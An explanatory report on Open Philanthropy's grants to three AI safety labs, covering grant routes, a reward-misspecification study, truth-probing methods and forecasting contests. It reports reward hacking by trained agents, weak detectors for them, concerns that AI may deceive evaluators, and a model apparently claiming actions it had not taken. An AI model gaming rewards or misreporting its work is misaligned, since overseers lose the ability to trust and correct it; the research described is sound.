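# Open Philanthropy's grants to the AI safety labs of Jacob Steinhardt, David Krueger and Sam Bowman

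## What did Open Philanthropy give the three labs, and by what routes?

Open Philanthropy is a philanthropic funder and adviser in San Francisco. It investigates possible grants and recommends them to donors, chiefly Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. When it changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025, it said it had directed more than $4 billion since 2014 (Coefficient Giving, 2025). One of its focus areas is potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence (AI). As part of this work, it funds university research on AI safety, particularly on alignment, which means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers or users intend.

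From 2019 to 2025, Open Philanthropy supported three professors who led AI safety labs. Jacob Steinhardt teaches in the statistics department at UC Berkeley. He previously worked for OpenAI and Open Philanthropy, according to *Jacob Steinhardt*, a profile by Schmidt Sciences, another of his funders. David Krueger ran a deep learning and alignment group at the University of Cambridge. Sam Bowman, at New York University, studied language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots.

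The grants with published amounts come to about $5.8 million. Of this, about $5.4 million was for Steinhardt's lab and his joint projects, $390,050 for Krueger's work and $40,000 for Bowman's. Krueger and Bowman received more than this, because both also had a part in a large April 2022 award for which Open Philanthropy published only the total.

### The published grants

Open Philanthropy keeps a public database of its grants on its website. Good Ventures, which funds most of them, publishes its own list, which repeats Open Philanthropy's descriptions and usually adds a date.

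The oldest grant to Steinhardt's lab, Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — AI Safety Research (2019)*, funded students to work on robustness (a model's ability to keep working on unusual or deliberately hostile inputs), value learning and other areas of machine learning. Two larger grants, Good Ventures' *Hofvarpnir Studios — Compute Cluster for AI Safety Research* in 2022 and *UC Berkeley — Compute Resources for AI Safety Research* in 2025, paid for compute, the processors and processor time needed to train and run models. A smaller grant, Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Course Development Support (Jacob Steinhardt)*, funded a forecasting course that Steinhardt developed with Danny Hernandez and Yan Zhang. Another, Good Ventures' *Forecasting Research Institute*, funded a joint project between that institute and Steinhardt's lab on a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions) for language models'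 forecasting ability. Open Philanthropy also gave Steinhardt money to help run the lab.

Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy both list a four-year grant to Cambridge for Krueger's research. Open Philanthropy separately supported his collaboration with the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a charity that spends money on behalf of university researchers. Bowman's only grant with a published amount, Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — Language Model Alignment Research*, also went through BERI. Krueger, Bowman and other researchers shared one award, Good Ventures' *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* (the "2022 pooled award" below).

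| Professor | Date | Amount | Legal recipient | Stated purpose | Listed by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt | December 2019 | $1,111,000 over three years | UC Berkeley | Research on AI risks, including funding for students | Good Ventures |
| Steinhardt | August 2021 | $53,983 over two years | UC Berkeley | Developing a forecasting course | Good Ventures |
| Steinhardt | March 2022 | $1,443,540 over three years | Hofvarpnir Studios | Creating and maintaining a compute cluster | Good Ventures |
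| Steinhardt | May 2025 | $2,587,634 over three years | UC Berkeley | Purchasing compute | Good Ventures |
| Steinhardt | Not given | $100,000 | Jacob Steinhardt | Operational support for the lab | Open Philanthropy |
| Steinhardt | Not given | $100,000 | Forecasting Research Institute | Forecasting benchmark, with Steinhardt's lab | Good Ventures |
| Krueger | April 2021 | $250,000 over four years | University of Cambridge, via Cambridge in America | Machine learning research | Open Philanthropy |
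| Krueger | April 2022 | $140,050 | BERI | BERI's collaboration with Krueger | Open Philanthropy |
| Bowman | June 2022 | $40,000 over three years | BERI | Dataset and methods for language model alignment research | Good Ventures |
| Krueger and Bowman | April 2022 | Unpublished shares of $16,604,737 | Two dozen researchers | Alignment projects with deep learning systems | Good Ventures |

Steinhardt's six grants add up to $5,396,157, or $5,342,174 without the forecasting course. Three quarters of the money was for compute. A single computing grant to Berkeley was several times larger than all the grants to Krueger and Bowman with published amounts combined, so comparing the three labs' totals is a little misleading. The gap in support for people was much narrower than the gap in totals.

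The table omits two related contracts. In the first, Open Philanthropy reimbursed Steinhardt, Daniel Kang, Yi Sun and Alex Zhai $2,351 for the technology costs of a study of robustness, especially against kinds of attack that a model's designers had not foreseen. The second, Good Ventures' *Hypermind — AI Forecasting*, was a $147,180 contract of March 2021 with Hypermind, a company that runs forecasting contests. Steinhardt's group held a contest on Hypermind that year, so the contract may well have paid for it, but Good Ventures' description does not mention him. The similarly named *Hypermind — AI Forecasting Tournament* was a separate $121,124 Good Ventures contract from the same month, for a tournament with the forecasting site Metaculus on hardware, benchmarks, research trends and the economic effects of AI.

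### Why the money took different routes

Open Philanthropy does not explain in these entries why it chose one route over another, though some of the reasons can be inferred fairly clearly from the pattern of grants.

Funders ordinarily pay for a professor's students through a grant to the university, because the university enrols them and usually pays them. Such a grant is also suitable for buying equipment that a lab wants to keep. Krueger's Cambridge grant went through Cambridge in America, the university's fundraising charity in the United States. An American foundation generally faces less paperwork when it gives to an American charity than to a foreign institution.

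BERI seems to have handled smaller and more flexible spending, for other labs too. Anca Dragan's robotics and AI lab at Berkeley received $775,000 through the university, according to Longterm Wiki's *UC Berkeley — InterACT Lab*. Open Philanthropy's *University of Illinois AI Alignment Research* lists a further $59,400 to the lab through BERI among its related grants. Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — Algorithmic Alignment Group* records $30,000 over three years through BERI for Dylan Hadfield-Menell's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. A charity outside the university can hire a contractor or pay a bill without going through the university's purchasing and hiring offices, and for sums this small the time saved may matter more than the money. Krueger's $140,050 is unusually large compared with these amounts.

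Open Philanthropy paid an outside organisation, Hofvarpnir Studios, to build and maintain the 2022 cluster. Three years later it gave the compute money to Berkeley itself, and it describes that grant only as support for purchasing compute.

Contracts are the hardest route to trace. Open Philanthropy says it typically does not publish pages for them. The $2,351 reimbursement is an exception, and Open Philanthropy could have had larger contracts with any of the three professors that are not in the database.

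Some grants also came through open calls for proposals, in which the funder announces a subject and researchers apply. These included Krueger's and Bowman's shares of the 2022 pooled award and two of the smaller Steinhardt grants. The grant for his forecasting course came from a call for new courses, and the one for his forecasting benchmark came from a call for tests of language model agents on consequential real-world tasks. A call lets a funder find people it does not already know and compare their proposals, but it can also be a convenient way to fund people it knows well.

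Money could also reach a lab through its students. Open Philanthropy ran a fellowship for doctoral students in AI, and a fellow's professor gains a researcher without receiving a grant. The table does not include this fellowship money.

### Reading the database

The entries change after publication, and the two lists do not always change together. The 2022 pooled award is the clearest case. Open Philanthropy's page of the same title gave the total as $14,459,002 in 2022. Open Philanthropy updated the figure to $15,700,072 in March 2024, and by May 2025 Good Ventures' list gave it as $16,604,737. All three versions list Bowman under "techniques for enhancing human feedback". Krueger appears only in the later two, under "truthful and honest AI".

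Krueger's share cannbe worked out from the $1,241,070 difference between the first two totals, because Surya Ganguli of Stanford and Daniel Kang of the University of Illinois joined the list in the same revision. Four people listed without a university also dropped off it: Monte MacDiarmid, Kevin Wang, Gabriel Recchia and James Payor. If Open Philanthropy subtracted their money from the total, the newcomers together received more than the difference. Open Philanthropy may also have revised the amounts for people who stayed on the list.

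The latest version of the list has 24 names, and an even split would give each about $690,000. That average is plausible because the call for proposals set a normal ceiling of $1 million per project, though the actual shares surely varied and the list may not be complete. If Bowman received about that much, his $40,000 through BERI was only about 5 percent of what Open Philanthropy gave him, and the published ranking of the three labs, with Bowman far behind Krueger, could easily be wrong. The missing shares are most likely to appear in the annual tax returns where American private foundations report their grants, or in professors' CVs, which often list awards.

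Good Ventures still lists Krueger's BERI grant, *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — David Krueger Collaboration*, at $40,000, although Open Philanthropy raised its figure to $140,050 in August 2023. For the pooled award, Good Ventures has the newer figure, so anyone adding up a professor's support has to check both lists. Bowman's BERI grant has also changed. Good Ventures notes an update in April 2024 but doesn't give the earlier amount.

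These grants don't amount to any lab's full budget, and other funders were active in the same field. ARM Fund's *David Krueger* lists a $200,000 award in February 2021 for computing at the Cambridge group, two months before Open Philanthropy's $250,000 grant. One reason given for the award was that the group had fewer than two graphics processors per member.

### What Open Philanthropy wanted from professors

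The entries for Steinhardt, Krueger and Bowman are only a few sentences long and give almost no reasoning. Earlier pages about other academics are longer and explain more. The closest parallel is Open Philanthropy's *Stanford University — Support for Percy Liang*, about a May 2017 grant to a machine learning professor who had been working on robustness, among other subjects. Daniel Dewey, then the programme officer for AI risk, investigated that grant and later investigated Krueger's Cambridge grant and the small robustness reimbursement, so similar reasoning presumably lay behind those two.

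Open Philanthropy said its grants to leading AI researchers were meant to build a pipeline of younger researchers, make progress on technical problems, and further establish AI safety as a field. Liang was to receive $1,337,600 over four years, enough to support about three graduate students, and planned to spend about a fifth of his own research time on the work. Open Philanthropy disagreed with him about which problems mattered most, but left his agenda fairly open because it expected discussion with him and other researchers to narrow the differences. Liang had already changed Dewey's mind about one line of research, persuading him that it was likely to be useful.

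According to the page, Open Philanthropy planned detailed reviews about every six months and, if time allowed, informal conversations about once a month. At the end of the grant, its technical advisers would judge the research and the next plans, and Open Philanthropy would consider how well the programme had brought students into the field. It thought the most likely reason for stopping would be that Liang decided alignment research was not a good fit for him or his students. This suggests that it was betting on Liang's continued interest at least as much as on any particular finding. Open Philanthropy later renewed the grant, recommending another $1.5 million over three years and again mentioning the pipeline of students into the field.

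A year before the first Liang grant, Open Philanthropy had given $5,555,550 over five years to start the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley, under the computer scientist Stuart Russell. *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016)* justifies the grant mostly by its expected benefits to the field. A well-funded centre at a major university would make it easier for researchers to learn about AI safety and perhaps build careers in it, and would help establish the subject within machine learning. Open Philanthropy's own unfinished study of how philanthropists build new fields had given it the impression that successful efforts often included new academic centres. It also knew of no other funder likely to contribute substantial money soon. It estimated a 50 percent chance that within two years the centre would be spending at least $2 million a year and have a reasonably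 good reputation with at least one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers. Researchers at the centre were also to use Steinhardt's 2022 cluster.

By the autumn of 2021 the approach was more like a conventional research competition. In the call for proposals behind the 2022 pooled award, Beckstead and Bergal warned that AI systems more capable than people might develop unintended goals and seek power to achieve them. Training AI systems with human feedback, a common method, could fail if people cannot judge complicated behaviour or if a system learns to deceive them. Applicants had to explain how their project would help with such failures or otherwise reduce the danger. Bowman's category covered ways to produce good training signals where human judgement would be too hard, costly or slow. Krueger's covered systems that avoid false statements and accurately report what they believe.

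The terms differed a good deal from Liang's. Projects would normally last no more than two years, and recipients had to send a three-page report every six months. Open Philanthropy said it would not renew these grants, although it might invite people who did outstanding work to apply for larger and longer ones. It did give one recipient, David Bau of Northeastern University, a separate $562,128 over two years for research on interpreting language models. A doctorate usually takes longer than two years, so a project grant of that length is a poor basis for a professor to take on a new student without other funding.

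Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) sought technical AI safety research, with about $40 million to spend over five months. It was still open to universities, but also to other kinds of applicant, including new and existing non-academic research organisations. Grants would typically run from $50,000 to $5 million. Academics could ask for start-up money for a new lab, even while still looking for a faculty job, or for help with computing and other research costs. The main reason given for the call was that many researchers and developers expected human-level AI within a decade, and Open Philanthropy wanted work that could reduce the risk of misaligned systems before then. In their announcement, Open Philanthropy staff described the call as partly an experiment to gauge demand for such funding. Steinhardt's last compute grant came in May 2025, while Open Philanthropy was handling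 these applications, but Good Ventures connects it to the 2022 cluster, not to this call.

### The size of the grants

Steinhardt's 2019 grant averaged about $370,000 a year, close to the usual amount for an established safety programme. Liang's first grant averaged about $334,000 a year, and Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — AI Safety Research* shows about $363,000 a year from 2017 for Anca Dragan and Sergey Levine, who planned to work on the project with four graduate students. Krueger's Cambridge grant was much smaller, at $62,500 a year. It was closer to the $100,375 over two years that Open Philanthropy gave for Jeff Clune's alignment research at the University of British Columbia.

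Liang's grant works out at roughly $110,000 per student per year, although it also supported some of his own research. At that rate, Krueger's grant would not have covered one student. Doctoral students cost less in Britain, so it may have gone further there, but it was not enough to run a lab. It looks more like a contribution to a new group that would need other funders, which Krueger's group had.

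### Insiders and mainstream academics

These grants are also relevant to whether AI safety has cut itself off from academia. The 2022 pooled award is fairly strong evidence that Open Philanthropy, at least, was trying to build ties with academics. Of the 24 people on the latest list, 23 were at universities or academic institutes, and the other, Peter Clark, was at the Allen Institute for AI, a research non-profit. Several, such as David Blei at Columbia and Dan Klein at Berkeley, were already known for mainstream machine learning or language research. The 2025 call also invited applications from people who had "barely thought about" its topics.

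Steinhardt, by contrast, had worked for Open Philanthropy, and his lab received far more in published grants than Krueger's or Bowman's. He also helped write the 2021 call. Bergal's index to it, *Open Philanthropy 2021 AI Alignment RFP*, lists him as a co-author of the research direction on measuring and forecasting risks. He is not on the list of recipients, so there is no sign that he gained from that call himself. Funders in small fields also often support former employees, because they are among the few people already working on the problem. Still, an academic without those connections had to compete for funding for a project of two years or less, while Steinhardt's lab had three-year grants for students and machines.

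## What did the money for Jacob Steinhardt's Berkeley lab pay for?

Steinhardt was an assistant professor at Berkeley when Open Philanthropy made its first grant to his lab in December 2019. He had earned his doctorate at Stanford, according to his Singapore Conference on AI biography, under Percy Liang, whose group Open Philanthropy had supported since 2017.

Steinhardt also advised Open Philanthropy. The Hertz Foundation, which made him a fellow in 2012, lists him in its profile *Jacob Steinhardt, PhD* as both a Berkeley professor and a technical adviser to the "Open Philanthropy Project". The profile is undated, but Open Philanthropy had dropped "Project" from its name by the time it described its 2020 fellowships, so he probably held both roles at around the time of the grant. Daniel Dewey investigated the grant for Open Philanthropy, whose short entry on it doesn't mention Steinhardt's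 advisory role.

The evidence that Liang's grant supported Steinhardt as a student is much weaker. The grant began in July 2017, probably near the end of his doctorate, and Open Philanthropy did not name the students it covered.

### The students and the three aims

The 2019 grant was to fund students working on robustness, value learning, aggregating preferences and "other areas of machine learning". Value learning means getting an AI system to use people's behaviour or judgements to work out what they want, so that a programmer doesn't have to write the goal down exactly. Aggregating preferences means combining the wishes of many people, who may disagree, into something a system can act on.

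Open Philanthropy did not name the students it expected its lab funding to support, but it separately gave fellowships to several of Steinhardt's students. The 2020 class included Dan Hendrycks, whom Steinhardt advised with Dawn Song, and Frances Ding, whom he advised with Moritz Hardt. Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2021 Class* lists Meena Jagadeesan, advised by Hardt, Michael Jordan and Steinhardt, and Collin Burns, an incoming Berkeley student with no adviser listed. Its *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2022 Class* does not list Steinhardt as an adviser to any of the eleven fellows, but it lists no adviser for three who were at Berkeley or about to start there.

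Fellows received a $40,000 stipend, $10,000 for research, and their tuition and fees every year through the fifth year of their doctorate, according to Coefficient Giving's *AI Fellowship*. Open Philanthropy's estimates come to about $230,000 per fellow in 2020 and $200,000 to $250,000 in 2021. The 2021 figure is uncertain because the announcement gives a total for four fellows but lists five. For Hendrycks, Ding and Jagadeesan together, the total is roughly $700,000, more than half the size of the 2019 grant. All three also had other advisers, so not all of this money should be counted as support for Steinhardt's lab.

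The lab's work fits the first two aims fairly well. Hendrycks studied how models perform in unfamiliar situations, which is robustness. He and Steinhardt also worked with others on training agents to behave morally, which is close to value learning. Work on aggregating preferences is harder to find. Jagadeesan's research on fairness and on the incentives that automated decisions create is related, but she was not mainly trying to combine conflicting wishes into one goal. The grant was worded loosely enough to allow such research.

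Very little of this work has a documented link to the 2019 grant. The clearest acknowledgement is in Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt's *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), where Steinhardt credited Open Philanthropy and the National Science Foundation with supporting him. Kush Bhatia had a JP Morgan fellowship, and Alexander Pan was at the California Institute of Technology. Steinhardt didn't specify a grant, but the 2019 award is the most likely source because the paper appeared in its third year. The evidence for the papers with Hendrycks, and for Burns's 2022 paper with Steinhardt, is the students' fellowships and the timing. This evidence is weaker because a fellowship supports a person rather than a particular project.

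### What happens when a reward is slightly wrong

Pan and colleagues studied reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. Designers often can't measure what they really want, so they reward a proxy, such as how long people watch videos instead of how satisfied they are. Scoring well on the proxy while doing badly on the real goal is called reward hacking. By 2022, researchers had collected many examples but had done little systematic study of when it happens.

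Pan and colleagues used four simulations: road traffic, COVID restrictions, insulin doses for a diabetic patient, and the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote a "true" reward for each and altered these rewards to make nine proxies. They trained agents on a proxy, scored them on the true reward, and repeated this with neural networks of different sizes. The largest network was 100 to 10,000 times the size of the smallest, depending on the simulation.

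In five of the nine cases, larger networks did worse on the true reward. In four of those, the true reward fell suddenly once the network passed a certain size, as the agent switched to a different kind of behaviour. Pan and colleagues called these sudden changes phase transitions.

In one of the traffic simulations, for example, cars join a motorway from a slip road, and the agent controls some of them. The true goal includes a short average commute, but the proxy rewards high average speed. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger ones learned to stop their cars on the slip road permanently. Traffic on the motorway then flowed freely and average speed rose, but the average commute became much longer because the stopped cars never arrived.

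Pan and colleagues sorted the proxies into three types, and a count of their results by type is informative:

| Error in the proxy | Example | Cases | True reward fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right goals, wrong weights | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | 4 | 1 |
| A different measure of the goal | Speed in place of commute time | 4 | 3 |
| Measuring only part of the area | Speed near the merge only | 1 | 1 |

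Nine cases are too few for a firm rule, but in these, getting the weights somewhat wrong was usually harmless, unlike measuring the wrong thing.

Some of the five failures are more convincing than others. In the insulin simulation, larger networks reduced the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar. This counts as a failure because the true reward was the expected cost to a poorer patient, with insulin at $0.32 a unit and an emergency visit at $1,350, and the safer treatment cost more. A well-insured patient might prefer it. In the COVID simulation, the larger network imposed restrictions early and kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low. It lost points only for the political damage of acting before the public could see an outbreak. The three traffic failures depend less on whose interests the researchers chose.

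Choosing a proxy that closely tracks the true goal may not be enough to prevent hacking. In most of the simulations the proxy and the true reward were positively correlated, and hacking happened anyway. A correlation measured on ordinary behaviour is weak evidence that the proxy will still track the true reward in the unusual behaviour that a stronger optimiser may find.

Pan and colleagues also tested whether detectors could catch the bad agents. The detectors measured how far an agent's choices differed from those of a trusted agent, usually a small one, in the same situations. One detector rated a bad agent as more suspicious than an acceptable one 88.9 percent of the time in a traffic task, but only 45.2 percent of the time in the COVID task. Guessing would give 50 percent. Every detector they reported scored below 60 percent on at least one task. The scores are rough because the test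 had only 74 agents, and one of the researchers had labelled them.

Later theoretical work has taken up the same problem from other directions. *Expectation Alignment* (2024) traces bad rewards to users' mistaken beliefs about what an agent can do, and proposes algorithms that ask users questions to find out what they meant. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) deals with language models trained on human preferences. Its model of a flawed reward is

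r = αq + (1 − α)s

where q is how acceptable an answer really is, s is some irrelevant feature that people happened to reward, and α is the weight on real acceptability. Suppose α is 0.7. A good but dull answer with q = 0.8 and s = 0.1 gets a reward of 0.59, while a worse but more polished one with q = 0.6 and s = 0.9 gets 0.69. Training would then favour the worse answer, even though most of the reward comes from the right thing. The paper includes an example in which training of this kind lowers the true acceptance rate.

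Both papers support the general worry, but neither repeats the 2022 experiments, so the phase transitions are the least settled part of the result. Pan and colleagues found them in networks far smaller than a modern language model (the trusted agent in one traffic task had a single hidden layer of four units).

### Looking for what a model represents as true

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) studied a related problem in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. A language model trained to imitate people may repeat their mistakes, and one trained to please them may produce errors that they can't spot. Burns and colleagues wanted to look for the truth in the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text, rather than in its output. They also wanted a method that didn't need to be given any right answers, since people may not know the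 answers to some future questions.

Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), starts with a yes-or-no question such as "Are cats mammals?" and makes two versions, one answered "Yes" and the other "No". The researchers run both through the model and record the activations. They subtract the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" version, and do the same for "No", so that the method can't simply pick up on the last word. Then they train a probe, a very small classifier, to turn each set of activations into a probability that the statement is true. If p₊ is the probability for "Yes" and p₋ the probability for "No", training minimises the sum of two penalties:

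- (p₊ − (1 − p₋))², which is zero when the two probabilities add up to one
- min(p₊, p₋)², which is zero when the probe completely rules out one of the answers

Without the second penalty, the probe could output 0.5 for every input. The researchers hoped that few features of a model's activations other than truth would satisfy both conditions.

Burns and colleagues tried CCS on six models and ten sets of questions. Excluding one model that had been trained on most of the same data, CCS was right 71.2 percent of the time. Asking the models directly, with a correction for any bias towards one answer, gave 67.2 percent. A probe trained on the right answers reached 83.7 percent, so CCS closed about a quarter of the gap between direct questioning and the trained probe.

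In the more interesting test, the researchers put a series of wrongly answered questions before the real one to encourage the model to keep making mistakes. With these misleading prompts, the accuracy of UnifiedQA's direct answers fell from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model went from 82.1 to 83.8 percent. This is consistent with the model still representing the right answer internally. However, the prompts didn't mislead most of the other models, so the result depends heavily on UnifiedQA. CCS also doesn't identify which of its two groups of answers is the true one. To score it, Burns and colleagues used whichever labelling gave the higher accuracy, though they described a method that could in principle identify the true group without labels.

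A year later, researchers at Google showed that the central assumption was wrong. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved that any yes-or-no feature of the questions can satisfy the two conditions perfectly, whether or not it has anything to do with truth. If a feature h equals 1 for some questions and 0 for the rest, we can set p₊ = h and p₋ = 1 − h. The probabilities then always add up to one, and one of them is always zero, so both penalties vanish.

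The proof shows that such probes exist, but training might still tend to find the truthful one, so Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments. They took film reviews, added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt, and applied CCS to Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. CCS's accuracy on whether the review was positive fell to 50 percent, no better than chance, and many of the probes had learned to detect perfectly which word had been added. In a more realistic version, the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, and the probes learned to predict her opinion.

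I think the accuracy figures from 2022 still hold, but the explanation for them doesn't. CCS seems to pick up whatever feature is most prominent, which in the original question sets was often the right answer. Burns and colleagues had found that a standard statistical method, which looks for the main direction of variation in the activations, often worked too. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) proposed a fix to CCS for cases where another feature is more prominent than knowledge. This may help with stray words like "Banana", but I find it harder to see how it would separate what a model represents as true from what it represents a character as believing. Farquhar and colleagues expected that problem to remain for future methods of this kind.

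### From students to processors

The two computing grants, for the Hofvarpnir cluster in 2022 and for more processors in 2025, totaled $4,031,174, more than three and a half times the grant for students.

The two papers help to explain the need. Burns and colleagues had to read a model's activations, which companies generally don't provide when they sell access to a model over the internet. Pan and colleagues had to train the same kind of agent repeatedly at different sizes. A lab can rent processors for such work, but buying them is often cheaper if it uses them most of the time. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit that Hendrycks co-founded, gives a similar reason for lending out its own machines. According to its *Compute Cluster*, useful safety research often requires cutting-edge models, and the expense keeps many researchers outside industry from doing it.

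Open Philanthropy doesn't give the number or type of processors in the Hofvarpnir cluster, which the lab was to share with CHAI, but the price allows a rough guess. A server with eight of Nvidia's A100 processors, the standard choice for AI research at the time, had a list price of about $200,000 when it came out in 2020. At that price, $1,443,540 would have bought seven servers, or 56 processors, with almost nothing left for electricity or staff. Cheaper suppliers could have provided more, but the cluster was probably less than half the size of CAIS's, which has 256 A100s. It would have been far smaller than the Kempner Institute's AI cluster at Harvard, which has 1,144 processors and is one of the largest at any university.

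The 2025 grant was worth about $863,000 a year, compared with $481,000 a year for the 2022 grant. It came just as the earlier grant's three years were ending, so it seems to have replaced and expanded that funding. Good Ventures lists the intended users as Steinhardt, his graduate students and "UC Berkeley affiliates", which could include CHAI, though the listing doesn't name it.

It is too early to judge the second grant by the lab's papers. CSAuthors lists a Steinhardt paper from May 2025 on how language models do addition when they learn a task from examples in the prompt, and one from July 2025 on how to build rigorous tests for AI agents. Both appeared so soon after the award that the researchers must have done most of the work on other machines. His other 2025 papers include one on which parts of a language model matter most for learning from examples, and one on using AI agents to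 draw out particular behaviours from language models.

### Transluce

Using AI to investigate other AI is also the main idea behind Transluce, a non-profit research lab that Steinhardt launched in October 2024 with Sarah Schwettmann, a researcher who had worked at MIT. He is its chief executive and she is its chief scientist. He had already won a Schmidt Sciences fellowship in 2023 to build AI systems that help people understand other AI systems.

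Transluce's best-known tool, Docent, helps people search through long records of what AI agents have done. More than 25 organisations have used it, including Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to Transluce. Transluce's staff also tested OpenAI's o3 model before release and found that it often claimed to have taken actions it hadn't. Some of their other work resembles what Burns attempted in 2022. They have trained models to describe in words what their own activations mean, and have used activations to uncover what a model has inferred about its user.

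Transluce has said little about who pays for this. In an appeal on Manifund, a website for funding charitable projects, it set a target of $11 million for the year and hoped to raise $2 million of that through the site. It said that about a fifth of its funding was earned revenue, but named no large donors. Steinhardt's Manifund page shows five gifts totaling $40,250, about 2 percent of what Transluce hoped to raise there. None of Open Philanthropy's grants for the Berkeley lab was for Transluce.

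Steinhardt still runs both Transluce and a Berkeley research group, according to LawZero's profile of him and his own profile for MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers. Neither profile includes how much time he spends on each. Open Philanthropy made its largest grant to the Berkeley lab seven months after he started Transluce, so it evidently expected the lab to remain active. Running a company-sized non-profit is usually a full-time job, though, so the students and other Berkeley researchers may use the new processors more than he does.

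## What did the forecasting contest on Hypermind find?

In August 2021 Steinhardt's group opened a contest on Hypermind to predict how fast AI would improve. His students Alex Wei, Collin Burns, Jean-Stanislas Denain and Dan Hendrycks wrote six questions, each with $5,000 in prizes. Two asked how much computing power different countries and organisations would use. The other four asked for the best score any AI system would have reached on a benchmark by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025.

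Steinhardt's group had helped make two of the benchmarks, MATH and MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding). MATH consists of maths competition problems, and a system has to produce the answer rather than choose it from a list. MMLU is a large set of multiple-choice questions from high school, college and professional exams. The other two benchmarks were Something Something v2, which tests whether a system can recognise actions in videos, and adversarial CIFAR-10, which tests robustness using images altered to fool the system.

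In 2021 the record score on MATH was 6.9 percent, and at least one person had told the group that the dataset was pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do.

The rules excluded some high scores. Metaculus' *MMLU SOTA in 2023-2025*, a later copy of the MMLU question, disqualifies models trained specifically on MMLU's data. It accepts models that a company has announced but not released. For MATH, Hendrycks said systems with a calculator didn't count, because a short program can solve many competition problems by trying every possible answer.

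### How the contest rewarded honesty

Forecasters gave a probability distribution for each score, which showed both what they expected and how unsure they were. Contests like this typically pay by a proper scoring rule, a formula under which people expect to earn the most by reporting what they believe.

A yes-or-no question shows how this works. Suppose a forecaster reports probability p that the MATH record will pass some level. The rule pays 1 − (1 − p)² dollars if it does and 1 − p² dollars if it doesn't. If she really thinks the chance is 70 percent, her expected earnings are:

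- reporting 0.7: 0.7 × 0.91 + 0.3 × 0.51 = $0.79
- reporting 0.9: 0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.19 = $0.75
- reporting 0.5: 0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.75 = $0.75

Exaggerating and hedging both cost her money. A simpler rule that paid p dollars if the answer was "yes" and 1 − p dollars if it was "no" would reward exaggeration, because she would expect $0.58 from an honest report and $0.70 from claiming to be certain. Proper rules for whole distributions also give an honest report the highest expected score.

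### The results

The first round went badly for the forecasters:

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Outcome | Inside the 90 percent range? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | No |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | No |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | Yes |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | 70.4% | 66.6% | Yes |

Robustness was the only one of the four benchmarks on which progress was slower than forecasters expected. Steinhardt found this somewhat worrying because it suggested that AI capabilities were improving faster than safety, though a single benchmark is weak evidence.

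The size of the forecasters' miss on MATH was partly luck. Google's Minerva model scored 50.3 percent, and the result came out on the day of the deadline. The previous record was about 7 percent, so if the deadline had been one day earlier, the forecasters would have looked slightly too optimistic. Their more serious mistake was to give almost no probability to a jump of this size. They had expected the record to reach only 52 percent by 2025, and even that pace had surprised Steinhardt.

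In July 2022 Steinhardt published his own forecasts for the following year, with his reasoning, and he later scored them in *AI Forecasting* (2023). The MATH record in June 2023 was 69.6 percent, at the 41st percentile of his distribution, so he had thought a higher score somewhat more likely than a lower one. The MMLU record, set by OpenAI's GPT-4, was at his 66th percentile. The crowd on Metaculus did about as well as he did. Hypermind's forecasters, who had a month longer, did well on MATH but missed badly on MMLU again. Steinhardt had publicly warned that their MMLU median of 72.5 percent was too low, because combining two existing models would already give about 74 percent.

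Two questions are too few to show that someone is a good forecaster, but Steinhardt also checked whether he had been right for the right reasons. He had identified most of the sources of improvement, but had forgotten that developers usually train larger models on more data, and that a new record-setting model might have had less specialised maths training than the previous one.

Steinhardt doesn't seem to have scored the last two rounds. He reviewed the first two on LessWrong but had published nothing there on the 2024 round by March 2025. Metaculus closed its two parallel questions in June 2025 and listed both as waiting to be resolved: *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* (2022) and *What will be state-of-the-art accuracy on the Massive Multitask dataset* (2022).

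The forecasters' first estimates for MATH, made in 2021, were too low for all four years. They predicted a record of 31 percent for 2024 and 52 percent for 2025. A record can't fall, and this one had passed both figures by June 2023.

### Why the forecasters missed

Steinhardt considered several explanations other than surprisingly fast progress. One was that the rewards were small. With 60 to 70 participants, the average payout was about $80 per benchmark, or $20 for each year's forecast. Hypermind's interface also capped how wide some forecasts could be, which would have made people look more certain than they were.

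Eli Lifland, a forecaster who took part, thought there was a 40 percent chance that his MMLU forecast would have covered the true result if the interface had let him widen it. He thought his MATH forecast would probably have missed even with a better interface.

Steinhardt had also paid a well-regarded forecasting group, Samotsvety, about $2,500 for a separate MATH forecast, made with a tool that had no such cap. Samotsvety's members gave about a 25 percent chance that the record would exceed 50.3 percent by 2026, and Minerva reached that score four years early. Better pay and better software would probably have reduced the errors on Hypermind but not eliminated them.

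A much larger study points the same way. In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 people, some of them experts in AI and other fields and some of them "superforecasters", generalists with strong track records. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the average probability that each group had put on what later happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
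|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
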